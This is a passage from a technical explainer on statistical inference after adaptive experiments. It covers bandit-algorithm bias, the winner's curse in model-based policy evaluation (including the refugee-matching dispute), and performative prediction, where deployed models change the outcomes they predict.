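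When an experiment combines these effects, the net bias can have either sign. One example is lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best option. Nie and colleagues show that an option's average after a fixed number of rounds is biased downward. But lil'UCB normally stops once it has tried one option far more often than all the others combined, and reports that option as the best. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported option's average is biased upward. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the options were further apart, because the algorithm then needed fewer samples before stopping.

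### The size of the bias and the cost of reducing it

Knowing the direction of the bias does not tell an analyst whether it matters. In August 2026 Wang and colleagues, whose example of a video platform appeared earlier, published a formula for its size under UCB1, a standard UCB algorithm. At round t, UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of

average + √(2 log t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that option. For every option except a single best one, the standardised bias, meaning the bias divided by the standard error, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of rounds.

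The bias shrinks slowly relative to the standard error. With three equally good options and outcomes that have a standard deviation of 0.99, the leading term of the formula puts each average about 0.36 standard errors too low after 1,000 rounds and about 0.25 too low after a million.

How much this bias matters depends on the option. If one option is clearly best, it gets nearly all the tries regardless of chance results, and its bias is negligible. The number of tries of a worse option grows only like log T, so its standard error stays large and its bias is roughly the square of that standard error. The main problem in estimating it is too little data. Options tied for best are the difficult case, because the algorithm keeps shifting between them in response to chance differences. Each gets a large share of the rounds, so its standard error is small, but its bias is comparable to its standard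 error.

This bias distorts the error rates of one-sided tests. Suppose a trial tests at the 5% level whether a treatment falls short of a required standard, and the treatment meets that standard exactly. With three tied treatments and 1,000 rounds, the test wrongly concludes that the treatment falls short about 6.8% of the time. For a two-sided test the leading errors cancel, so the usual 95% interval still contains the true value about 95% of the time, but when it misses, it is more often too low than too high. I would therefore worry less about an interval in a research report than about a rule that drops a treatment when its average falls below a threshold.

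An algorithm can reduce the bias by exploring more, but this increases its regret, the expected reward lost compared with always picking the best option. For a family of algorithms that includes UCB1, Wang and colleagues prove that the standardised bias multiplied by the square root of the regret approaches a constant in the long run. Halving this bias therefore requires about four times the regret. For the website, that would mean showing many more visitors headlines that are probably worse.

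### Weighting without extreme weights

Inverse propensity weighting removes the bias when the algorithm chooses at random with known, positive probabilities. But its estimates may not follow a normal distribution, which the margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show this with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. In the first half, each treatment has a 50% chance of being picked. In the second half, the one with the higher average so far has a 90% chance. If treatment 1 is ahead at halfway, its second-half records get a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the estimate of its average is fairly precise. If it is behind, they get a weight of 10, and the standard deviation of the second half's contribution is three times as large. Across many trials, the estimates are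 a mixture of these two cases, with more extreme values than a bell curve. This remains true with a million observations per trial, because luck in the first half still determines which case a trial falls into.

Their remedy is to make the weights less extreme. In the simplest version, they multiply each weighted outcome by the square root of its propensity, then divide the total by the sum of those square roots over all rounds. Every round then contributes the same amount of variance, whether the treatment was ahead or behind. Some bias returns because the divisor depends on the results, but it vanishes as the experiment grows. The three methods compare as follows for the coin with a second-flip probability of 0.9 or 0.1.

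| Method | Average estimate | Highest possible estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Square-root weighting | 0.44 | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| Full inverse propensity weighting | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.83 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from 0.5. Full weighting gives an estimate of 5 in one run out of 40, although a success rate cannot exceed 1, and it would be biased without those runs. The plain average is the most accurate here despite its bias. It also often had the lowest error in the much longer simulations by Hadad and colleagues, which used a form of Thompson sampling. However, its confidence intervals contained the true value far too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. Applying adaptive weighting to doubly robust estimates gave intervals with roughly correct coverage.

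The method requires the algorithm to keep trying poor options more often than one designed purely for low regret would. Estimation is harder still when the best option varies from person to person. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, simulate a treatment that is best for 60% of people and wrong for the other 40%, and estimate what would happen if everyone received it. As Thompson sampling learns, it gives the treatment to fewer and fewer of the 40%, so the data become less suited to estimating this. The direct method has the same downward bias as the averages, while the doubly robust estimator occasionally produces extreme values.

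Zhan and colleagues therefore adjust the weights separately for each type of person, so that scarce data on the others don't reduce the weight given to good data on the 60%. Their guarantee of a normal distribution requires the algorithm's long-term behaviour to be similar each time it is run. An algorithm that is too greedy can fail this condition, since a few early results may permanently decide which option it favours.

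### Checking the results before the end

Adaptive weighting does not solve the problem of optional stopping, where the results determine when the experiment ends. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024), a review of these methods, warns that reweighting may fail in this case. An analyst might compare a new policy with the current one, find the result inconclusive, and collect more data. The final sample size then depends on the earlier results. If there is no real difference and the analyst runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

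Anytime-valid inference allows for this repeated checking. An ordinary 95% confidence interval comes with a separate guarantee for each sample size n:

for every n, P(the interval at n contains the true value) ≥ 0.95.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a single guarantee for all of them together:

P(the interval at n contains the true value for every n) ≥ 0.95.

With a confidence sequence, the analyst can check the interval after every observation and stop at any time. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, construct confidence sequences for the value of a target policy while the logging policy is still learning. A company could monitor the interval for a new policy's value and switch to that policy once the whole interval lies above the old policy's value.

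These intervals do not require an upper limit on the importance weights. This helps when, for example, a trial gives most people a new treatment with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. A method based on the largest possible weight must allow for a weight of 1,000, but Waudby-Smith and colleagues use the variation that appears in the data. They assume that outcomes lie within a known range and that the logging policy's actions do not affect later situations or outcomes.

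Being able to stop at any time usually requires a wider interval. Hadad and colleagues found that confidence sequences for the plain average were valid but often wide. If a trial has a fixed end date and nobody will act on the results before then, I think the extra width is hard to justify.

### Algorithms that do not choose at random

The results so far fully determine a UCB algorithm's next choice, so each option's propensity is either 0 or 1 and propensities provide no useful weights. This rules out both adaptive weighting and the off-policy intervals of Waudby-Smith and colleagues. Confidence sequences for an option's plain average still work because they do not use propensities, but they require the analyst to know something about the outcomes in advance, such as their range.

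Ordinary confidence intervals may also work if the algorithm is stable. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, explain that an algorithm is stable if the number of times it tries each option becomes predictable, in percentage terms, as the experiment grows. The averages then approach a normal distribution almost as if the sample sizes had been fixed beforehand. According to *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024), UCB1 is stable even when options are tied, and it ends up trying the tied options nearly equally often. Ordinary intervals are often much shorter than anytime-valid ones.

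Stability does not remove the slowly shrinking bias that Wang and colleagues measured. For tied options under UCB1, they suggest shifting the threshold of a one-sided test by

(σ / √(2 log T)) × (1 − 1/m),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and m is the number of tied best options. With σ = 0.99, m = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the shift is about 0.18, so a test for a shortfall should reject below −1.82 instead of −1.64. The correction assumes normally distributed outcomes, and in practice the analyst has to estimate both σ and m. Deciding whether options are exactly tied or merely close is not easy.

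Praharaj and Khamaru prove that a family of UCB-type algorithms known as MOSS is unstable. These algorithms improve on UCB1's worst-case regret by exploring less once an option has had many tries. Randomized algorithms can be unstable too. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, shows that when options tie for best under Thompson sampling, their shares of the tries remain unpredictable however long the experiment runs, and their averages do not become normally distributed. This may help explain why Hadad and colleagues found such poor coverage for the plain average when options were equal. Han simulates the non-normal distribution, which depends only on how many options are tied, and builds intervals from it. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) instead changes the algorithm, adding a bonus like UCB's that makes it stable.

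An algorithm can also lose stability because its model of the outcomes is wrong. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives examples in which LinUCB, a widely used contextual bandit algorithm, may fail to stabilize for this reason. An analyst who uses ordinary confidence intervals would then be relying on the same wrong model as the algorithm.

### Estimating the value of the algorithm itself

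The website cannot judge how well the bandit algorithm performs overall just from how good each headline is. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the average reward over the whole run is an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's expected average reward. This average avoids the problem with the coin because its denominator is fixed rather than a random count. However, the usual margin of error can be badly wrong.

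Suppose an algorithm briefly tries two options, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, and then uses the apparent winner for 10,000 rounds. If it picks the better option in 80% of runs, its expected average reward is about 0.66. But a single run will produce an average close to either 0.70 or 0.50, with an apparent margin of error of about 0.01, so neither interval contains 0.66. The 10,000 outcomes give a precise estimate of the chosen option's success rate but hardly any information about how often the algorithm picks the better option.

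*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating each option's outcome distribution from the log, then running the algorithm many times in a simulation based on those estimates. Its confidence interval also accounts for errors in the estimates. In the paper's tests, including one based on a trial of payments for taking part in a phone survey in Uganda, the interval kept its stated coverage where standard methods often fell short. The method does not need importance weights and can evaluate any algorithm the analyst can run in a simulation. However, it needs enough data on every option, including those with poor results, which the algorithm is designed to avoid.

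## Why do policies look better on the data used to choose them?

Suppose a company has ten policies, each with a true value of 50 points. It tests each one on a separate group of customers and gets an estimate with a standard error of one point. Each estimate is right on average. The company then keeps the policy with the highest estimate, which is 51.54 on average. The chosen policy's true value is still 50, so its estimate is about 1.5 points too high on average.

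The winner's curse comes entirely from choosing the policy with the best estimate, so unlike the biases of adaptive sampling, it arises even when the sample sizes are fixed in advance. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated its size for up to ten equally good options, and the same calculation extends to larger numbers.

| Equally good policies | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors | How often the winner's ordinary 95% interval contains its true value |
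|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. Call the policy with the highest estimate the winner and the one with the highest true value the best. Then

winner's estimate − winner's value ≥ winner's estimate − best's value ≥ best's estimate − best's value.

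The first step holds because no policy has a higher true value than the best policy, and the second because no policy has a higher estimate than the winner. The last difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first difference averages at least zero.

The bias shrinks when one policy is clearly ahead. For two policies whose true values are d standard errors apart, the bias is 0.56 × exp(−d²/4) standard errors, which falls to 0.21 when d is 2. The bias also shrinks when the estimates share errors. If an unusually good month raised all ten estimates equally, it would not affect which policy was chosen.

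Picking the policy with the highest estimate may still be the right decision. The mistake is to promise that it will perform as well as its estimate. To correct for this, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose the true values of the ten policies vary around 50 with a standard deviation of one point, the same as the standard error. The best guess for each policy is then halfway between its estimate and 50. The highest estimate averages about 52.2, and halving its distance from 50 gives 51.1, which matches the average true value of the policy selected. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst needs a source for the prior.

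### What an optimiser does with a model's errors

A learned policy is usually chosen from a very large set of possible policies. With ten possible reminder messages and 1,000 patients, there are 10 to the power of 1,000 ways to assign the messages. An optimiser searches this set by picking the message with the best predicted result for each patient.

Suppose the ten messages work equally well for everyone, and the model's predicted success rates have independent random errors of about 5 percentage points. If a rule fixed beforehand chooses the messages, these errors nearly cancel over 1,000 patients, leaving the average prediction off by about 0.16 points. But the optimiser picks the message with the most favourable error for each patient, so the average prediction for its policy is about 7.7 points too high, and adding patients does not reduce this.

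Evaluating the policy with the same model would therefore show a gain of 7.7 points where there is none. This is common. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, use it to optimise decisions and report the improvement. They found 55, and all but two used the direct method described earlier, also called model-based evaluation. Of those 53 papers, 35 evaluated the policy with the same model that produced it. Nine reported a confidence interval, but none of these intervals accounted for the optimisation. The search favoured papers with an improvement stated in the abstract, so these figures do not describe the journal as a whole.

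### Four justifications that are not enough

Many of the papers gave no justification for this method. Bastani and colleagues group the reasons that others gave under four headings.

1. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated. It predicts well on fresh data, changes little when refitted to another sample, and gives probabilities that match observed frequencies.
2. The actions in the log were random, so no hidden reason for choosing them distorts the comparison.
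3. The model is well specified, meaning that the family of models it comes from includes the truth.
4. The analyst used sample splitting, choosing the policy with one part of the data and evaluating it with a model fitted to another part.

Sample splitting does solve the problem in the example of the ten messages. A second model has its own random errors, unrelated to the ones the optimiser selected, and these cancel over many patients. But two models can also make the same systematic mistake. In the notation used earlier, with r̂ now the evaluation model and r the true average outcome, the bias is

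E[ Σ_a π(a | s) × (r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)) ].

This is the evaluation model's average error on the actions the new policy would take. An ordinary accuracy test measures the model's error on the actions in the log, and that error can be much smaller.

Bastani and colleagues construct two examples to show how large the difference can be. In a version of the first, a drug's benefit rises linearly from 0 at dose 0 to 100 at dose 0.99, then falls to 0 at dose 1. The logged doses are random and evenly spread. The analyst has unlimited data without noise and fits a straight line through zero, for which the best slope is (1 + 0.99) × 100 / 2 = 99.5. This line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. The optimiser picks the line's highest point, dose 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the real benefit is 0. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves give the same line.

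Few real drugs would behave like this. The example needs such a sharp drop because it has only one variable. With many personal characteristics and many actions, far more combinations are rare, and a model can be badly wrong about those while still predicting well on average.

A straight line is the wrong model for that drug, so one might hope that a more flexible model would avoid the problem. The second example has a well-specified model and still goes wrong, because of regularisation, the practice of restraining a model so that it does not fit noise. Refugees go to location A or location B, and each has a characteristic x that averages zero. The expected outcome is bx in both places, so matching people to places achieves nothing. The analyst fits

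outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx,

where t is 1 for location B and 0 for location A. The truth is β₂ = b with the other coefficients at zero.

Nearly everyone in the log went to B, where x and tx are equal, so the data determine the sum β₂ + β₃ but not how it divides between the two coefficients. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. If β₂ + β₃ = b, this penalty is b²/2 when each coefficient is b/2 and b² when one of them is b and the other is zero, so the method splits the effect equally. The fitted model then predicts bx at B but only bx/2 at A.

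A now looks better than B for people with negative x, so the policy sends them to A. The model's estimate of the average gain is b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, when the true gain is zero. A model fitted to a second sample divides the effect in the same way. Accuracy tests don't detect the error because hardly anyone in the log went to A.

In this proof, A becomes rarer as the sample grows. Bastani and colleagues accept that a well-specified model's bias disappears in the long run, so their point is about the amounts of data people actually have.

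### Refugee matching where no match could help

Resettlement agencies in the United States choose where to send arriving refugees, and many record whether each refugee has a job after 90 days. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and other researchers proposed training a model on past placements and using it to match new arrivals to locations. They and a later group used model-based evaluation to estimate employment gains of between 22% and 75%.

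Bastani and colleagues tested that method on simulated refugees whose characteristics and placements imitated the published American data. They made each person's chance of employment the sum of a personal part and a location part. For example, if two refugees contribute 0.30 and 0.10, and two locations contribute 0.20 and 0.05, the expected number of jobs is 0.65 regardless of who goes where. Because every location was filled to capacity, no matching could beat random assignment.

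They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to match 1,000 others to 43 locations, repeating the test 250 times. The method from the 2018 paper gave spurious gains of around 60%. It fits a separate model for each location using boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. Two other types of model gave smaller spurious gains, though the ranking changed under other versions of the simulation. The models looked fairly accurate and well calibrated on the usual checks.

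The later refugee paper had tested its gains by refitting the model to resampled versions of the training data. In the simulation, this kind of check did not reduce the bias for one type of model, reduced it for boosted trees, and removed most of it for the third type. Refitting shows whether a result is stable, but it does not detect an error that recurs in every refit.

Inverse propensity weighting was right on average in the simulation but too noisy to be useful. It can only use refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them. If all 43 locations were the same size, that would be about 23 of the 1,000. Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem, in which there is enough data to fit a convincing model but not enough to check its predictions. They also say their simulation does not prove that the real matching policies are ineffective.

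### The refugee researchers' reply

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded with estimates that use refugees' recorded outcomes from Global Refuge, a large American resettlement agency. Based on checks of the data and conversations with the agency, they treat past placement as effectively random for refugees whom the agency could place freely.

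The table shows estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Employment under the agency's own placements was 33.7% in the original data and 34.2% in the newer data. "Pooled" means combining all locations that received under 1% of refugees into one, to avoid very large weights.

| Data | Model-based | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
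| Original, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Newer | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

The reply covers ten set-ups, each with three estimates that use recorded outcomes. All 30 are positive, but six of their intervals include zero and a seventh starts at zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results.

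That conclusion is stronger than the intervals support. In the first row, the model-based gain exceeds the doubly robust one by 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so a bias as large as the whole reported gain remains possible. The 30 estimates also come from overlapping groups of refugees, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 30 separate studies would be. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the variance formula treats each person's placement as independent, although the agency places families together.

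Still, the evidence somewhat favours a real benefit, though its size is uncertain. This is compatible with the simulation, because a method that produces large estimated gains where none exist provides poor evidence of a gain even when the gain is real.

A randomised trial could settle the matter more directly. The Immigration Policy Lab (2018), which developed the matching algorithm, announced one in Switzerland with 2,000 people, half placed with the algorithm's guidance and half at random. According to Stanford, testing began in 2020, with the aim of improving employment after three years. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, an undated project page, says the employment outcomes are not yet ready to analyse.

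### When model-based evaluation is defensible

Bansak and colleagues suggest why their models may have avoided the curse. If regularisation shrinks the predicted differences between locations, a model may find a good matching and still underestimate its benefit. Their newer models are Bayesian, so each prediction averages over what is plausible given the data and a prior. If the prior is reasonable, these predictions remain right on average even for the options the optimiser picks, as in the example of halving the distance to 50.

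Whether regularisation makes an estimate cautious depends on what it shrinks. The ridge example would have given the correct answer if the penalty had applied only to β₃, the coefficient that lets the characteristic matter differently in the two locations. The model would then have assigned the whole effect to x and predicted no gain from matching. Fitting a separate model for each location can instead exaggerate the gain. Where a location has few records, regularisation pulls its predictions towards that location's average, so the location looks unusually good for people who would struggle anywhere. The simulated boosted trees had such regularisation and still predicted large false gains.

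Model-based evaluation is easier to defend when the model is just an average for each of a few options, as in a randomised test of web pages, because those averages are unbiased and the analyst can correct for choosing the highest. It may also be defensible when good independent evidence supports the prior. In other cases, the analyst can at least repeat the entire procedure on simulated data in which targeting has no effect, as Bastani and colleagues did. If the procedure still reports a large gain, that is a clear warning, but a small gain proves little because the real errors may differ from the simulated ones.

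Even an unreliable model can be useful for proposing a policy, or as the starting point of a doubly robust estimate on separate data.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to learn the policy on one part of the log and evaluate it on the rest by inverse propensity weighting. This differs from the sample splitting that failed above because the held-out part supplies real outcomes instead of another model's predictions. The method requires known propensities and overlap, and the analyst can no longer use the held-out records to improve the policy. The analyst must also choose one policy before looking at the held-out outcomes, because trying ten policies on them and reporting the best would bring back the winner's curse.

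Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, applied this repair to a trial of text messages encouraging flu vaccination. The trial had randomly assigned patients of an American pharmacy chain to one of 22 messages or to none. A model trained on 474,667 patients picked the most promising option for each person and predicted a 20% increase in vaccinations. The weighted estimate from 203,429 other patients was an increase of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. Only about 9,000 of those patients had received the option the policy would have picked.

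Post-selection inference corrects for the choice itself, so no data has to be set aside. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of these methods, explains that an ordinary confidence interval has the right coverage only for an option named in advance. For ten independent estimates, a blunt correction widens the margin of error from 1.96 to 2.80 standard errors. All ten intervals then contain their true values together 95% of the time, so the chosen option's interval contains its true value at least that often.

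Conditional methods instead consider how the winner's estimate would vary across repetitions in which that option won. Suppose the runner-up has an estimate of 50 and the standard error is one point. If the winner's estimate is 53, the correction is negligible. If it is 50.1, a conditional estimate can fall to about 43, the true value at which half of the option's wins would be by 0.1 points or less, and the confidence interval is very wide.

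In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) get shorter intervals by adding some randomness to the selection. The selected options are nearly as good as those chosen by taking the top scores. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that some existing methods are sensitive to tuning choices in small samples and that another gives needlessly wide intervals.

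*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) applies post-selection inference to a finite set of policies evaluated from logged data. Such corrections generally need an unbiased estimate for every candidate, so they do not fix a biased model that tailors actions to individuals. They also do not improve the policy itself, so if its real benefit is too small to detect, a correct interval will only show that.

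Inference-aware policy optimisation (2025) changes the policy so that its benefit is easier to confirm. It takes into account both the expected improvement and the z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its weighted estimate. A policy that stays close to the logging policy has smaller weights and therefore a smaller standard error. The method shifts each person's action probabilities further where the expected benefit is large and the outcomes are predictable.

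Suppose a trial used a coin flip to decide whether each of 800 people got a treatment. The treatment raises everyone's outcome by 0.2 on average, but outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one half of the group and 2 in the other. For simplicity, assume outcomes average 0.1 with the treatment and −0.1 without it. The paper's formulas give the following comparison.

| | Treat everyone | Policy with the highest z-score |
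|---|---|---|
| Chance of treatment, predictable half | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of treatment, noisy half | 100% | 53% |
| Average improvement over the coin flip | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| Expected z-score | 1.94 | 4.12 |

The second policy is much more likely to pass a significance test, but it gives up almost half of the improvement. It leaves many people in the noisy half untreated, although they would benefit just as much. Policies between these two offer a larger benefit than the second, with somewhat less confidence.

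In the vaccination data, one such policy achieved about the same 3.5% increase as the original policy, this time significant at the 95% level. It gave 47% of patients a fixed option and chose at random for the others. A more cautious policy reached 99% confidence with half the improvement. The model's forecasts for these policies were still far too high, so the held-out test remained necessary. The 2025 paper also simulated refugee matching. The method found policies with significant gains when the right location could make a small difference, while ordinary optimisation did not. None of the method's policies passed the test when no matching could help.

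## What changes when deploying a model alters the outcomes it predicts?

A held-out sample guards against the winner's curse because the people in it resemble those the policy will serve later. Deploying a model can break that resemblance. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. When the bank tests a new risk model on its old loans, it sees how borrowers behaved at the interest rates they were charged under the old model.

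Researchers call predictions performative when they alter the outcomes they predict. Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an act instead of describing something. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. A performative prediction can be self-negating or self-fulfilling, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A warning that a patient will soon be back in hospital may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

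Social scientists worried that forecasts could change the outcomes they predict long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that statistics could never deliver reliable economic forecasts, because people would act on the forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true even if people react to it. Suppose a candidate benefits from good polls, so that a forecast share of ŷ leads to an actual share of 0.3 + 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 50% would be wrong, because the candidate would get 55%, but a forecast of 60% would come true. Such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the actual share varies continuously with the forecast.

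### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into machine learning. In its framework, a model has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a record z, which contains a person's features and outcome. Ordinary machine learning assumes that all records come from one fixed distribution, but here the distribution depends on which model is deployed. The distribution map D gives the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying model θ. The developer generally does not know D and learns about it only by deploying models.

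In this notation, a model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes this number in two ways, through the predictions and through the data. The decoupled performative risk separates the two:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Testing a new model θ′ on a log collected while an old model θ was in use estimates the loss θ′ would have on data collected under θ.

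A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ produces, so θ′ = θ minimises DPR(θ, θ′). Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest PR(θ) of all models when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A developer can check stability with data from a single deployment, but checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform after deployment, which the log does not contain.

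### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature x, which is 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is

1/2 + μx + εθx.

Here μ is the strength of the pattern that exists without any forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

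Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Before deployment, heads comes up 70% of the time when x is 1 and 30% when x is −1, so a model fitted to those data has θ = 0.2. Deploying it moves the true probabilities to 75% and 25%, and its forecasts are now too cautious. A stable model has to match the probabilities that it causes, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. To find the optimal model, we can write out the performative risk:

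PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. The table gives each model's expected loss on three sets of data.

| Model | Pre-deployment data | Stable model's data | Its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment (θ = 0.2) | 0.210 | 0.183 | 0.190 |
| Stable (θ = 0.267) | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.4) | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.170 |

Ranking the models on pre-deployment data gives the exact reverse of their ranking after deployment. The model that performs best after deployment does no better on pre-deployment data than forecasting 50% every time.

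The optimal model achieves a lower loss than the stable model by making forecasts that are too extreme. When x is 1, it forecasts a 90% chance of heads, while the true chance under its influence is 80%. This error adds 0.1², or 0.01, to its loss, but the extreme forecast also makes the coin easier to predict. Even a forecast that matches the true probability p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% and 0.179 at the stable model's 76.7%.

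Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to a low loss "learning", which means predicting well under current conditions, and "steering", which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. While the stable model is in use, the optimal model has a loss of 0.197 on the current data. Deploying the optimal model would lower that loss by 0.027 through steering, which gives its performative risk of 0.170. A test on the current data doesn't measure this reduction.

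Routine retraining would even replace the optimal model with a worse one. On the data the optimal model produces, a model with θ = 0.3 has a loss of 0.160, while the optimal model has a loss of 0.170, so a developer would switch. Once deployed, the replacement has a loss of 0.175. Further rounds of retraining raise the loss to 0.179, although each new model has a lower loss than the previous one on the data used to choose it.

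A model that beats every rival on its own data is stable, but it may still be far from optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an extreme example. An event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average and passes every calibration test that varies continuously with the forecast. Yet the expected squared error is about 0.25, nearly the worst possible here. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01.

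To find the better solution, the forecaster has to learn how the data respond to deployment. This is easy in the coin example if the forecaster knows that the response is linear. The pattern's strength is 0.2 before deployment and 0.25 under the first model, which is enough to calculate ε and then the optimum. For a real population, nobody knows the shape of the response, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that estimating it introduces its own errors.

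### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, retraining on the latest data produces models with θ = 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on. Each round closes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1.

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. Changing the parameters by a distance of 1 may shift the data by at most ε, measured by how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
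- β is the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β when a record moves by a distance of 1. (The proof needs the same limit when θ moves.)
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. It is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as θ moves away from its best value.

Changing the deployed model by 1 shifts the data by up to ε, which changes the slope of the loss by up to εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its minimum moves by at most the ratio εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the previous round did. For the coin, only the outcomes shift, β and γ are both 2, and the ratio is 0.25. Ten rounds are guaranteed to cut the distance to the stable model by a factor of about 1,000 if the ratio is 0.5, but by only about 10% if it is 0.99.

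A small ε also keeps the stable and optimal models close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a record moves. If ε in the coin example were 0.05, the two models would have nearly equal losses of 0.2057 and 0.2056. These results assume unlimited data. With finite samples, each round also has sampling error. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derive confidence intervals for this error in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*.

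If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. For simplicity, assume all the students are alike and graduate only if they get help. The school starts by predicting 100%, so it gives no help and nobody graduates. The retrained model predicts 0%, so everybody gets help and graduates. The next model predicts 100% again, and the cycle repeats. No stable model exists, because no students graduate if the prediction is 50% or more, and all of them graduate if it is lower. This example is adapted from Perdomo and colleagues.

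The example breaks the condition because the outcome jumps at the cutoff, so no finite ε limits the response. Such jumps are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, where students just below the cutoff for help were noticeably more likely to graduate than those just above it. It also cites a proof that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even without jumps, once the ratio is clearly above 1.

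### Choosing among several models at random

Farina and Perdomo avoid these problems by letting the developer pick a model at random from a mixture for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that the developer can reach approximate stability in this sense however the population responds.

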